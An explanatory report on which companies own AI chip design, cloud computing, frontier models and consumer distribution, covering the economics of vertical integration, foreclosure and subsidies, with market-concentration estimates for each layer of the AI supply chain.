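# Companies that own AI chips, cloud computing, leading models and access to users

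## The layers of AI production and the ways a company can hold them

AI products such as chatbots come out of a chain of separate industries. One group of firms designs chips, another runs the data centres that house them, and a third trains AI models in those data centres. The models reach people through phones, browsers, search engines and office software. Each stage is a layer, and the layers together make up the stack. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) uses two terms from industrial economics for firms that trade along this chain. The supplier is upstream, and the buyer, which is closer to the people using the product, is downstream.

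A company that owns two or more successive layers is vertically integrated. A full-stack company holds a substantial position in four layers: chip design, cloud computing, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and consumer distribution (the products and default settings through which people come to AI). Alphabet, the parent of Google, is the clearest case. Its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) describes a "full-stack approach", and *AI 軍備競賽重心轉移* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language overview of the industry, identifies Google as the only company integrated from hardware to applications. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Elon Musk's companies, Apple and the large Chinese technology firms hold other combinations of layers, in other ways.

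### One request, from chip to phone

Suppose someone opens Gemini, Google's chatbot, on an Android phone and asks how to get from Lyon to Turin by train. The reply takes a few seconds, but it depends on work that began years earlier with the design of a chip.

Designing a chip means planning its circuits. Google has designed its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), for about a decade. In April 2026 it announced an eighth generation in two versions. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes one as a chip for training models and the other as a chip for inference, which means running a finished model to answer a request. The train question is a job for the inference chip. Google shares some of the design work with other companies. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* names Broadcom as its partner on the training chip and MediaTek as its partner on the inference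 chip. Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom. All of them still buy or rent large numbers of chips from Nvidia, which designs graphics processing units (GPUs) and sells them to any customer that export law allows.

None of these companies makes its own chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates Google's TPUs, turning the designs into silicon in its factories. (Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* and The Next Web disagree on which TSMC process Google will use.) TSMC in turn needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one working part. Akimitsu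 traces the chain further up, to electricity and to refined minerals such as gallium, nearly all of which comes from China.

A "full-stack" company holds four layers but still depends on outside suppliers. Alphabet tells investors that it relies on contract manufacturers for servers, that only a small number of qualified suppliers can make specialised AI chips, and that competitors may claim the available capacity first. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis of AI costs, estimates that designing a custom chip removes only one cost, the profit margin of a seller such as Nvidia. For a newcomer building a data centre from scratch, it estimates a gain of at most 25 to 30 per cent over newcomers that buy their chips. It also gives a newcomer without a secure memory supply a more than 60 per cent chance of losing money, however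 good its chip is. These probabilities are judgements and apply only to newcomers. Google has an existing fleet and far more buying power, but it also has to get its memory from other companies.

The finished chips go into data centres, where thousands of them work together. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025. Google divides this capacity among its own model developers, its other products and outside customers of its cloud. Cloud computing is the rental of such capacity. Operators of very large fleets of data centres are called hyperscalers, and Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity at the same date. Hyperscalers also rent from others. Alphabet leases data centres from other operators, and Meta has rented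 capacity from Google. Data centres depend on electricity, and in the United States, Akimitsu notes, a new generator typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid.

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, trains Gemini on this capacity. Training takes place before anyone uses the model, and adjusts the billions of numbers that make it up until its predictions are good. A developer can then put the model into its own products or sell access through an API, an interface that lets another company's software send requests to the model, with the company paying for each use. Google's cloud sells access to more than 200 models this way, including some from outside developers, so Google earns money even when a customer picks a competitor of Gemini.

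The application turns the model into a product. It stores the conversation, adds its own instructions and may look up information, such as a timetable, before the model writes the reply. Alphabet has put Gemini models into all 15 of its products that have at least half a billion users, and the Gemini app had reached a billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). An application maker doesn't have to train a model from scratch. Anysphere, which develops the programming tool Cursor, reduced its dependence on expensive APIs by adapting a freely downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, with data from its users' sessions. SpaceX bought Anysphere in June 2026 for $60 billion in shares.

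The last layer is the device. The phone runs Android, which Google also owns, so Google can place its assistant where users can easily reach it. On other hardware, Google needs the manufacturer's agreement, and Alphabet warns investors that some manufacturers may choose to leave its products off their devices.

When a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the same question, a different company is responsible for almost every step. Anthropic trains the model and writes the app. It rents most of its computing from Amazon and Google, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports, and much of it runs on chips that those two companies designed. The user's phone is probably made by Apple or runs Google's software. Anthropic is a specialised lab, a company whose main business is developing frontier models, and two of its largest suppliers sell models that compete with its own.

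### Five ways of holding a layer

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records supply, investment and ownership as different kinds of tie between organisations. It covers some 37,000 ties among about 4,500 organisations, extracted from public documents with a language model. It misses private deals, and its coverage is best around the large model developers. Saying that Amazon "has" Anthropic or that Microsoft "has" OpenAI hides which kinds of tie are involved, and each kind carries different rights. These rights include a right to refuse service, which lets its holder stop supplying someone, and a right to command, which lets its holder tell the people who run a layer what to do.

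A company that owns several layers outright can move resources between them and direct the work done in each. Alphabet, for example, can move TPUs from cloud customers to Gemini or set Gemini's developers a new goal, and its employees must carry out the decision. Existing contracts and competition law limit how far it can go.

A minority investment does not by itself give the investor control of a company. The investor gains if its shares rise in value and may negotiate a board seat or a veto over certain decisions, but the other shareholders can outvote it. In 2023, Amazon invested $1.25 billion for a minority stake in Anthropic, the first part of a commitment of up to $4 billion. That stake does not entitle Amazon to decide what Anthropic trains.

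A long contract entitles the buyer only to the service it describes. The supplier can refuse service only where the terms allow it, for instance when the contract ends or the customer breaks a condition of use. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its Colossus supercomputer, 林 reports. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196* that Anthropic was SpaceX's largest computing customer by October 2026. SpaceX could decline to renew the contract, but it has no say over Anthropic's research.

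A company often both invests in another and signs a contract with it, which gives it more influence than either would alone. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and how the labs then spent heavily on their investors' cloud services or chips. The investor earns from both its shares and the computing it sells. It still cannot give the lab orders, but the lab's managers know that a large shareholder is also the supplier they would find hardest to replace.

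One shareholder can control two companies without either owning any part of the other. A person with enough votes in both can have one supply the other, or have either turn away a third party. Musk's position at SpaceX and Tesla is the best-known example, though he has much firmer voting control at SpaceX. The shareholder exercises this power through two boards, whose directors owe duties to the other investors in each company.

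A state can direct a company without owning any of its shares. It can block a sale by refusing an export licence, and where its law or political system permits, it can also order a company to act. China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, as Akimitsu recounts, and in 2024 it barred shipments of both metals to American buyers. The United States also restricts exports to China. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, and Nvidia wanted to sell them, but the sale depended on Washington's approval.

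### The chokepoint question

A chokepoint is a supplier or gateway that others cannot readily replace, so it can stop them by refusing to deal with them. Refusal is a greater threat than a higher price, and Akimitsu uses one equation to explain why. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. Gallium's share of the cost of a chip is close to zero, so even a steep rise in its price barely changes the chip's cost, but a manufacturer that needs gallium and cannot get any cannot make the chip.

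The chokepoint question is whether the owner of one layer of AI can stop or steer all the other layers, and if so, which layer that is. It has three usual answers.

Suppliers of chips and computing power make up one layer of AI production. No model can be trained or run without hardware. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the argument by Sastry and colleagues that computing power is unusually easy to detect, count and withhold, and that a handful of firms control its manufacture.

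Others point to the model developers, because hardware does not determine what an AI system will do. The developer chooses what the system learns, which requests it refuses and on what terms others may build on it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how developers also make it hard for downstream businesses to leave, by bundling models with tools and deployment systems.

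The argument for distributors is that many people use whatever assistant comes with their phone or office software, and the owner of that gateway can change the model behind it. 字母榜's *全栈AI，其实是个陷阱？* ("Is full-stack AI actually a trap?", 2026) uses the history of Windows, Google search and the iPhone to argue that a platform needs only one gateway that rivals can neither copy nor bypass.

Any of these positions might give a company power over a market, the ability to set prices, shut out rivals or dictate terms to customers with few alternatives. Power over a society is the ability to decide matters that people must live with whether or not they are customers. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) sees market power gradually becoming power over a society in the form of "private governance", where a company's terms and technical choices act as rules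 that the people affected can hardly negotiate or contest.

### Companies and layers

The table shows which layers each company is in as of late 2026, not how strong it is in them. "Owned" means the company has its own operation in the layer, even if that is a chip design programme that has yet to deliver at scale. "Rented" means it pays to use another company's operation, and "invested" means it holds a minority stake in one. "Distribution" means a gateway such as an operating system, browser, search engine, shop or social network, but not a chatbot's own app.

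| Company | AI chip design | Data centres and cloud | Models | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | owned | owned, rented | owned, invested | owned |
| Microsoft | owned | owned, rented | owned, invested | owned |
| Amazon | owned | owned, rented | owned, invested | owned |
| Meta | owned | owned, rented | owned | owned |
| SpaceX (with xAI and X) and Tesla | owned | owned | owned | owned |
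| Apple | owned | owned, rented | owned, rented | owned |
| Nvidia | owned | rented, invested | owned, invested | absent |
| OpenAI | owned | rented | owned | owned |
| Anthropic | rented | rented | owned | absent |
| Alibaba | owned | owned | owned, invested | owned |
| Huawei | owned | owned | owned | owned |
| Baidu | owned | owned | owned | owned |
| Tencent | owned, invested | owned | owned, invested | owned |
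| ByteDance | owned | owned, rented | owned | owned |

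## How owning adjacent layers changes prices, access and entry

Most of the companies in the table own at least two adjacent layers. That can change what they charge, whom they supply and how easily new companies can enter the market. Some of these changes help users and others hurt them, and a single merger can cause both kinds. Economists developed most of the theory about these effects by studying older industries such as cable television and telephones.

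### Two markups or one

Gabrielsen, Johansen and Shaffer (2018) recount that in the mid-twentieth century, American courts were beginning to treat a merger between a supplier and its customer as illegal in itself, much like a merger between competitors. Spengler (1950) replied in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* that such a merger can raise profits and lower prices at the same time. When the two companies are separate and both have market power, each adds its own markup and the final price includes both, which economists call double marginalisation.

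Suppose one developer is the only seller of a certain kind of AI model, and one app maker is the only company that turns it into a product. Each unit of use costs the developer 20 to supply, and the app maker has no costs beyond what it pays the developer. Users buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q.

A single firm that owns both businesses earns a profit of (P − 20)Q, which is (80 − Q)Q. Its profit peaks at 40 × 40 = 1,600, when it sells 40 units at a price of 60.

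If the companies are separate, the developer sets a wholesale price W. The app maker earns (100 − Q − W)Q and maximises this by selling Q = (100 − W)/2 units. The developer foresees this and sets W = 60, which maximises its own profit of (W − 20)(100 − W)/2. The app maker then sells 20 units at a price of 80. The developer earns 800 and the app maker 400, so together they earn 1,200.

A merger would therefore add 400 to the companies' joint profit and 600 to consumer surplus, which is the difference between what users would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. With this demand curve, consumer surplus equals Q²/2, so it would rise from 200 to 800. Both gains arise because a merged firm would take into account all the sales lost to its markups, while separate companies each ignore the sales the other loses.

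A contract can sometimes remove the double markup without common ownership. *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) describes one such contract, the two-part tariff. In this example, the developer would charge its cost of 20 per unit plus a fixed fee. The app maker would then choose to buy 40 units, and the fee would determine how the two companies split the 1,600 profit. But the developer has to know the app maker's business well to set the right fee. Pay-per-use API pricing produces two markups, although a large customer may be able to negotiate different terms. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Riordan cites research finding that cable operators that owned channels sold more subscriptions, as the theory predicts, and a study of yoghurt that found no double markup.

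### Whether one monopoly can become two

Now suppose many app makers compete, so apps sell for the wholesale price of the model. If the developer charges 60, users also pay 60 and buy 40 units, and the developer earns the full profit of 1,600. It would earn no more if it owned every app. In the 1970s Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others of the Chicago School used this single-monopoly-profit argument against the fear that a monopolist in one layer would want to take over the next.

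*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes an example from Posner. A customer will pay $1 for a computation that takes one second of machine time and ten punch cards, which sell for 1 cent each. A computer monopolist can charge 90 cents for the second. If it makes customers buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the cards take up the whole dollar, so it can't charge anything for the machine time.

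Whinston objects that the argument assumes a competitive market for cards, with costs that do not depend on scale. A rival with large fixed costs needs a certain volume of sales to survive. A monopolist that sells its two products only as a bundle can take away enough of those sales to make the rival close down. In the simplest version of his model, bundling is profitable only if the monopolist commits to it in advance, for instance through product design. IBM was accused of building more storage into its processors to shut out makers of compatible memory.

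He also found that the Chicago conclusion holds when nobody can use the second product without the monopolised one, because the monopolist then gains from competition in the second market and has no reason to tie. If buyers have an inferior substitute for the monopolised product, tying can be profitable again. Much of AI looks more like this case, since a slower chip or a weaker model is good enough for many purposes.

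If one of two suppliers merges with a customer and stops selling to that customer's rival, the rival has to buy from the other supplier, which can then charge more. Bork also argued, in Salop's summary, that a merger only rearranges who buys from whom, but that is less reassuring when there are few suppliers. In *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) modelled the incentives of both the merged firm and the remaining suppliers. They found that foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or supplying it on worse terms, can be the equilibrium.

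*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) questions whether the monopolist can collect its single profit. To earn 1,600, the developer has to hold total sales to 40 units. Suppose it offers each of two competing app makers 20 units for 1,200. Once the second has signed, the developer and the first can do better with a private deal for 30 units. Total sales rise to 50 units and the price falls from 60 to 50. The first app maker's units now yield 900 over cost instead of 800, while the second has paid 1,200 for units that bring in 1,000. The second app maker can foresee this, so it turns down the original offer.

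When contracts are secret, each app maker buys about 27 units in the equilibrium Rey and Tirole consider most plausible. If the developer merges with one app maker and stops supplying the other, it no longer gains from undercutting, because it would be undercutting its own app business.

| Arrangement | Price | Units | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and one app maker, separate | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 |
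| Developer and two competing app makers, secret contracts | 47 | 53 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| Developer merged with an app maker, no outside supply | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

Whether merging raises or lowers the price depends on how much app makers competed beforehand. Merging lowers the price from 80 in the first arrangement and raises it from 47 in the second.

Rey and Tirole report an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which people played these roles for money. Secret contracts did often lead to higher output and lower profit, and integration largely prevented this. But customers rejected lopsided offers more often than the theory predicts. The field evidence is mixed. Riordan cites a study of cement and concrete in which prices fell as local markets became more integrated. Integrated cable television operators sold more subscriptions but also kept rival channels off their systems.

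### When it pays to refuse a rival

Many of these companies sell to their own competitors, as Google does when it rents computing to Anthropic. *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (Zenger, 2020) lists what the European Commission asks about a merger that would put a company in this position: whether the company could cut rivals off, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether this would harm users.

Suppose a company owns both a cloud and a chatbot, and a rival chatbot runs on its cloud. The company earns an upstream margin, m_u, on each customer the rival serves through that cloud. If it refuses to supply the rival, it loses that margin on all of them but wins a share of them, D, for its own chatbot. It earns a margin of m_d on each customer it wins, counting the computing at cost. As a first approximation, refusal raises the company's profit if D × m_d is greater than m_u.

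Suppose a company supplies a rival and earns a margin of 20 (m_u) for each of the rival's customers, and 50 (m_d) for each customer it serves itself. If the rival has 100 customers, refusing to supply it costs the company 2,000. If 30% of those customers switch to the company (D = 0.3), it earns 1,500 from them and ends up 500 worse off. If 50% switch, it earns 2,500 and ends up 500 better off. It breaks even if 40% switch.

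An alternative supplier can reverse the result. In the case where D is 0.5, suppose the rival can move part of its service to another cloud and keep 40 of its 100 customers. Half of the 60 who leave choose the company's own chatbot, so D drops to 0.3. The company still loses 2,000 in cloud margin, and refusing is no longer profitable.

Pittman's *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust and Merger Analysis* (2021) illustrates the method with the joint venture between Comcast, a cable operator, and NBCU, which makes programmes. The method is rough, and Zenger points out that it holds prices fixed and covers only outright refusal to supply rivals, although a company usually earns more by supplying them on worse terms. Airlines that owned reservation systems treated rivals this way before an American regulator intervened. Rey and Tirole write that smaller airlines paid high fees and got poor positions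 on screens that most travel agents did not scroll through. With an input like the gallium in Akimitsu's example, delay or lower quality would hurt a rival more than a higher price.

Merging companies sometimes argue that a high margin (m_u) makes refusal too expensive. Zenger thinks this is often wrong, because a high margin usually means that customers lack alternatives, in which case D is also high.

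Shortages further reduce the cost of refusing to supply a rival. If a cloud company has a queue of customers, another customer will take the capacity it denies the rival, so it loses almost no revenue. The other clouds are probably full too, so the rival can't switch. When AI companies are competing for chips, both terms of the inequality may therefore favour refusal more than they would in an ordinary market.

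Partial ownership also changes the calculation. If the cloud company owns only 30 per cent of the chatbot, it bears the whole loss of 20 per customer but receives only 30 per cent of the gain, or 7.5 at D = 0.5. The incentive is much stronger for a person who controls the cloud through a 20 per cent stake and owns the chatbot outright, since that person bears only 4 of the 20. *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (Levy, Spiegel and Gilo, 2018) finds that how profitable it is to buy a partial stake and then foreclose depends on who owned the target beforehand and how the target is governed.

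A company that supplies its rival may compete with it less aggressively. For example, if each customer it takes from the rival brings in 50 but costs it 20 in lost cloud margin, it gains only 30. Kadner-Graziano (2024), in *Vertical mergers without foreclosure*, calls this the stakeholder effect. It pushes prices up even though nobody has lost access, and partly for this reason he considers the overall effect of vertical mergers "seldom clear".

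### Subsidies, data, confidential plans and entry

A company that owns several layers can sell one at a loss and subsidize it from another, and its accounts may not show whether it does. In the first example, a merged firm that charges its app division 60 for the model and sells the app at 60 reports no profit on the app, although the model and the app together earn 1,600. An independent app maker that pays 60 for the model and matches the app's price has nothing left for its own costs.

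Rey and Tirole discuss a rule against this kind of squeeze, under which the company may charge rivals no more than its retail price minus its own retail cost. If it sells the app for 60 and running the app costs it 10, rivals pay at most 50 for the model. They doubt that the rule achieves much where nobody regulates the retail price, because the company can raise both prices together.

Selling at a loss to drive out a competitor pays off only if the company can recover its losses after the competitor has gone. A company with large profits in search or online shopping can sustain these losses for longer than a lab that depends on investors.

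**Data.** Usage can improve the model, as when Anysphere adapted Kimi K2.5 with session data, or help the application's maker learn to get more out of a given model. A company that owns both layers can benefit either way, while a separate developer depends on what its customers agree to share. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring the learning by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing what it costs them to adapt that model and an unfamiliar one to new tasks. If practice helps equally with both, it does not tie a customer to its supplier.

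**Confidential plans.** A supplier also learns about its customers' plans. A cloud company can see how much computing a rival lab has ordered and for when, which may reveal the timing of a new model. Salop and Culley (2015) list the misuse of competitors' sensitive information as a harm separate from foreclosure. Nokia, whose phone software also ran on rivals' phones, put the software in a separate division and restricted the flow of information between that division and the rest of the company.

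Customers who don't trust such walls can buy elsewhere, and the risk of losing them can outweigh the benefits of integration for the supplier. Rey and Tirole use this to explain why AT&T gave up its equipment business in 1995. The regional telephone companies were among its biggest equipment customers and were about to compete with it in telephone service. They had reason to fear that AT&T would favour its own network, and might have turned to other manufacturers.

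**Entry.** A newcomer normally enters one layer and trades with companies in the others, which gets harder as those companies integrate. *Double Marginalization and Vertical Integration* (2021) finds that a buyer with a supplier of its own is less likely to purchase from independent ones. If every cloud company used only chips of its own design, a new chip designer would have to build data centres as well. If it had an independent one-in-three chance of success in each layer, its chance of succeeding in both would be one in nine. The US Department of Justice's guidelines of the 1980s named higher barriers to entry as a possible ground for challenging vertical mergers. Zenger adds that fear alone can keep a newcomer out, since it may not want to depend on a supplier that could later cut it off, even if the supplier never does.

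The effects of owning a second layer depend partly on whether the company built it or bought it. Riordan presumes that a company that builds new facilities usually expands the market, and he worries more about acquisitions. When Google or Amazon designs a chip, it adds a chip designer to the market, whereas buying an existing supplier adds no new one and may force that supplier's other customers to look elsewhere.

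### Merging a model developer with its customer

Xu and colleagues combine several of these effects in an economic model first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026. A developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, a company that builds an application on it. In the first of two periods, the developer has no competitor. It chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools to release. In the second period, a rival enters with an equally capable AI model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

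The deployer chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model, and people use a better application more. In the first period this effort costs cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant and η is the developer's openness. Openness therefore lowers this cost, but what the developer has published also helps the deployer adapt the rival's model later, which divides the cost of switching by 1 + η. Experience divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where Q is the first period's effort and k is the strength of learning. The deployer stays if kQ is at least η.

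When k is small, a separate developer charges the high fee, shares information fully and lets the deployer leave. When k is larger, it withholds information to make leaving harder. When k is larger still, it cuts the fee so that the deployer builds up more experience.

Integration removes the fee, as in Spengler's argument. The merged firm also chooses full openness, because it no longer risks losing the deployer as a customer. In the main version, however, the merged firm has to use its own model in both periods. If learning is strong, the deployer would have stayed without the merger, and joint profit, consumer surplus and total welfare all rise. If learning is weak, the merger can prevent a switch worth more than the saved fee, and all three can fall.

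In Xu and colleagues' illustrations, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, and the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5. With no learning, their formulas imply that the merger cuts consumer surplus from about 104 to 39. The two companies gain from merging once k is above roughly 0.12, but users gain only above 0.17, so between those values the companies would want a merger that leaves their users worse off. Nobody has estimated these values from data, so the size of that gap in real markets is unknown.

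The economic model has only one deployer, so a merged firm has no competing applications whose access to the AI model it could restrict. This may make integration look better than it would be in a market with several deployers. The economic model also holds the quality of the underlying AI models fixed, so it leaves out any effect of a merger on research.

Much depends on whether the merged firm must use only its own model. In an extension, the firm can use the rival's model for part of its work, and does so wherever that is more profitable. Users are then better off than under a complete tie. A cloud company that offers outside models alongside its own is closer to this version. But if learning is strong enough, the firm goes back to using its own model for everything, and welfare can fall at that point because the firm ignores the losses to its users and the rival.

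## Measuring concentration within layers and across them

Refusing to supply a customer does the most harm when the customer has few other suppliers. Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with a hundred firms of 1% each scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

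Squaring market shares gives large firms most of the weight. The largest of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory has about 57% of sales. If the other two have 22% and 21%, the index is 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, and the largest firm accounts for more than three-quarters of it.

American competition authorities have treated a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023. Their previous threshold, set in 2010, was 2,500. Akimitsu compiled these estimates for July 2026, and the last column converts each index into the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

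| Layer or step | Largest share | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | near 10,000 | 1.0 |

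AI chips are not in the table because Akimitsu gives only the leading supplier's share, about 86%. That share alone would add almost 7,400 to a concentration index. It is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, in which Google's TPUs make up around a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Akimitsu's figure may be a share of revenue instead. Chip sales figures can also miss chips that a company designs and keeps for itself, so they are least reliable for integrated companies.

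Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply towards the raw inputs, and that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated layer. The finding of high concentration upstream is solid, because ASML is the only maker of its type of machine however one counts. The low concentration scores downstream are much less certain.

### Why the model and cloud scores may be too low

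The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. Its data leave out most consumer use, such as conversations in ChatGPT or the Gemini app, and use by businesses that buy directly from a model's developer. Chinese models that anyone can download drew about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. That is probably far above their share of all AI use, since OpenAI and Google each reach around a billion people through their own products.

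A single firm with 43% of a market puts the index above 1,800, whatever the other shares are, because 43² is 1,849. If one assistant accounted for that much of all AI use, which OpenRouter's traffic can't rule out, the model layer would count as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu also calculates an index of around 490 for 2025 from the number of frontier models each developer released, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one with a billion users. Grouping the same list of models by country instead of by developer gives an index roughly ten times as high, about 5,500 for 2026, although that year's data cover only 23 models. Akimitsu's scores for minerals, such as 9,804 for gallium, also measure concentration by country. They are not comparable with the 1,410 for cloud companies, because a country can contain many competing producers.

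Akimitsu uses the cloud figure as a substitute for installed computing capacity, but it measures revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and web hosting. It also leaves out companies that use their data centres mainly for themselves. Meta, for example, owns one of the largest fleets of AI chips but had no cloud division when Epoch AI studied it.

A smaller problem is that Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that a source names. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging gives an index of 8,100, and the remaining 10% adds nothing. Even if one rival held all of that 10%, the index would rise only to 8,200.

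### Who owns the chips

Counting chips gives a better estimate of the capacity that companies control. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest hyperscalers had 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains the conversion, which compares chips by their peak 8-bit operations per second. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Actual performance depends on the work the chips do.

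Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from the designer's revenue and average prices. It then divides them among owners. For Nvidia, it starts from the company's statements that its biggest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and uses analysts' estimates to split that half between them. It checks the result against what the customers report spending on buildings and equipment. Meta, for instance, accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during a year of rapid AI expansion, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also allows for the discounts that hyperscalers get. They pay roughly 5 to 10% less than smaller cloud companies, so they get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price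 implies.

To estimate the error, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. It reports the median and an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the interval runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which owns more. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, all of Nvidia's customers own fewer, but their order may stay the same.

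Some of the inputs are weak:

- Analysts have published little about Oracle's purchases, so Epoch AI relies heavily on Oracle's total investment.
- Epoch AI puts Meta's share of AMD's main AI chips in 2025 anywhere between 30 and 60%.
- The data leave out chips that Meta and Microsoft designed. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own, and including them would raise the hyperscalers' share.
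- Designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler. The chips may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later.
- Smugglers brought an estimated 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI assumes that these did not come from the hyperscalers' purchases, so they affect China's share but not the 71%.

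A newsletter post by Epoch AI gives lower figures for the same five companies, with their share rising from around 60% at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds. The share rises in both versions, but the levels differ by four points, which is half the reported increase.

Five companies can hold a 71% share without producing a high HHI. Google holds about 25% of the total, and if the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the five would add about 1,150 to the index. Unequal shares would add somewhat more. The result also depends on counting chips by owner. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists both among the largest users.

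Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of the 71% estimate because the data were not final. In newer work on the location of chips, it finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (summarised by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). These figures are by country, so they do not update the shares of individual companies.

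Those shares can change quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock also grew 2.5-fold during 2026, chips bought that year would make up 60% of it by December. Some of those chips may have gone to new kinds of owner. Epoch AI credits every TPU made through 2025 to Google, but it expected Anthropic to buy a significant number outright in 2026.

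### Counting links between organisations

Market shares and chip counts describe one layer at a time. Cen and colleagues map the ties between organisations in different layers, in a dataset they updated in November 2026. Starting with 36 model developers, they searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022, and collected more than 13,000 readable documents. They then ran a language model over each document twice to extract relationships, recording the type and direction of each and whether it was established or only proposed.

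The raw output had about 100,000 entries and 15,400 names. Cen and colleagues merged different names for the same organisation, so that DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini all became Google. They removed individual people, rivalries, public statements and ties that had ended, and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times. They also combined reports of the same kind of tie between the same two organisations in the same month. These steps cut the entries to about 37,000 ties. They selected 50 random entries to check by hand. Of these, 45 were right in every respect, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four because the sources were unavailable.

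Google has the most links (1,345), ahead of Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031) and OpenAI (981). It also has the highest betweenness score (0.163), ahead of Nvidia (0.120) and Microsoft (0.115). Betweenness measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest route between two others. But OpenAI leads in PageRank, which gives more weight to links from well-connected organisations, and Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream.

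The method may partly explain Google's lead. Google AI and DeepMind were separate names on the starting list, so Google got two sets of searches. The method also merges all of Alphabet's AI work into one organisation but keeps xAI and X separate, even though SpaceX owns both.

The number of links is also a poor guide to market share. A small software trial and a contract worth billions of dollars can each count as one link. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging but is not among the 15 organisations with the most links. A supplier that is impossible to replace can still deal directly with only a few customers.

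Cen and colleagues calculate an HHI from each company's share of reported relationships. On the 10,000-point scale, it is about 200 for the whole network, 360 for ties concerning models and 540 for ties concerning chips and computing. These low values do not mean that the markets are competitive, because the network includes thousands of small companies and counts a tie again in every month that someone reports it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, appears in all 48 months. Cen and colleagues expect the index to be higher if companies are weighted by revenue.

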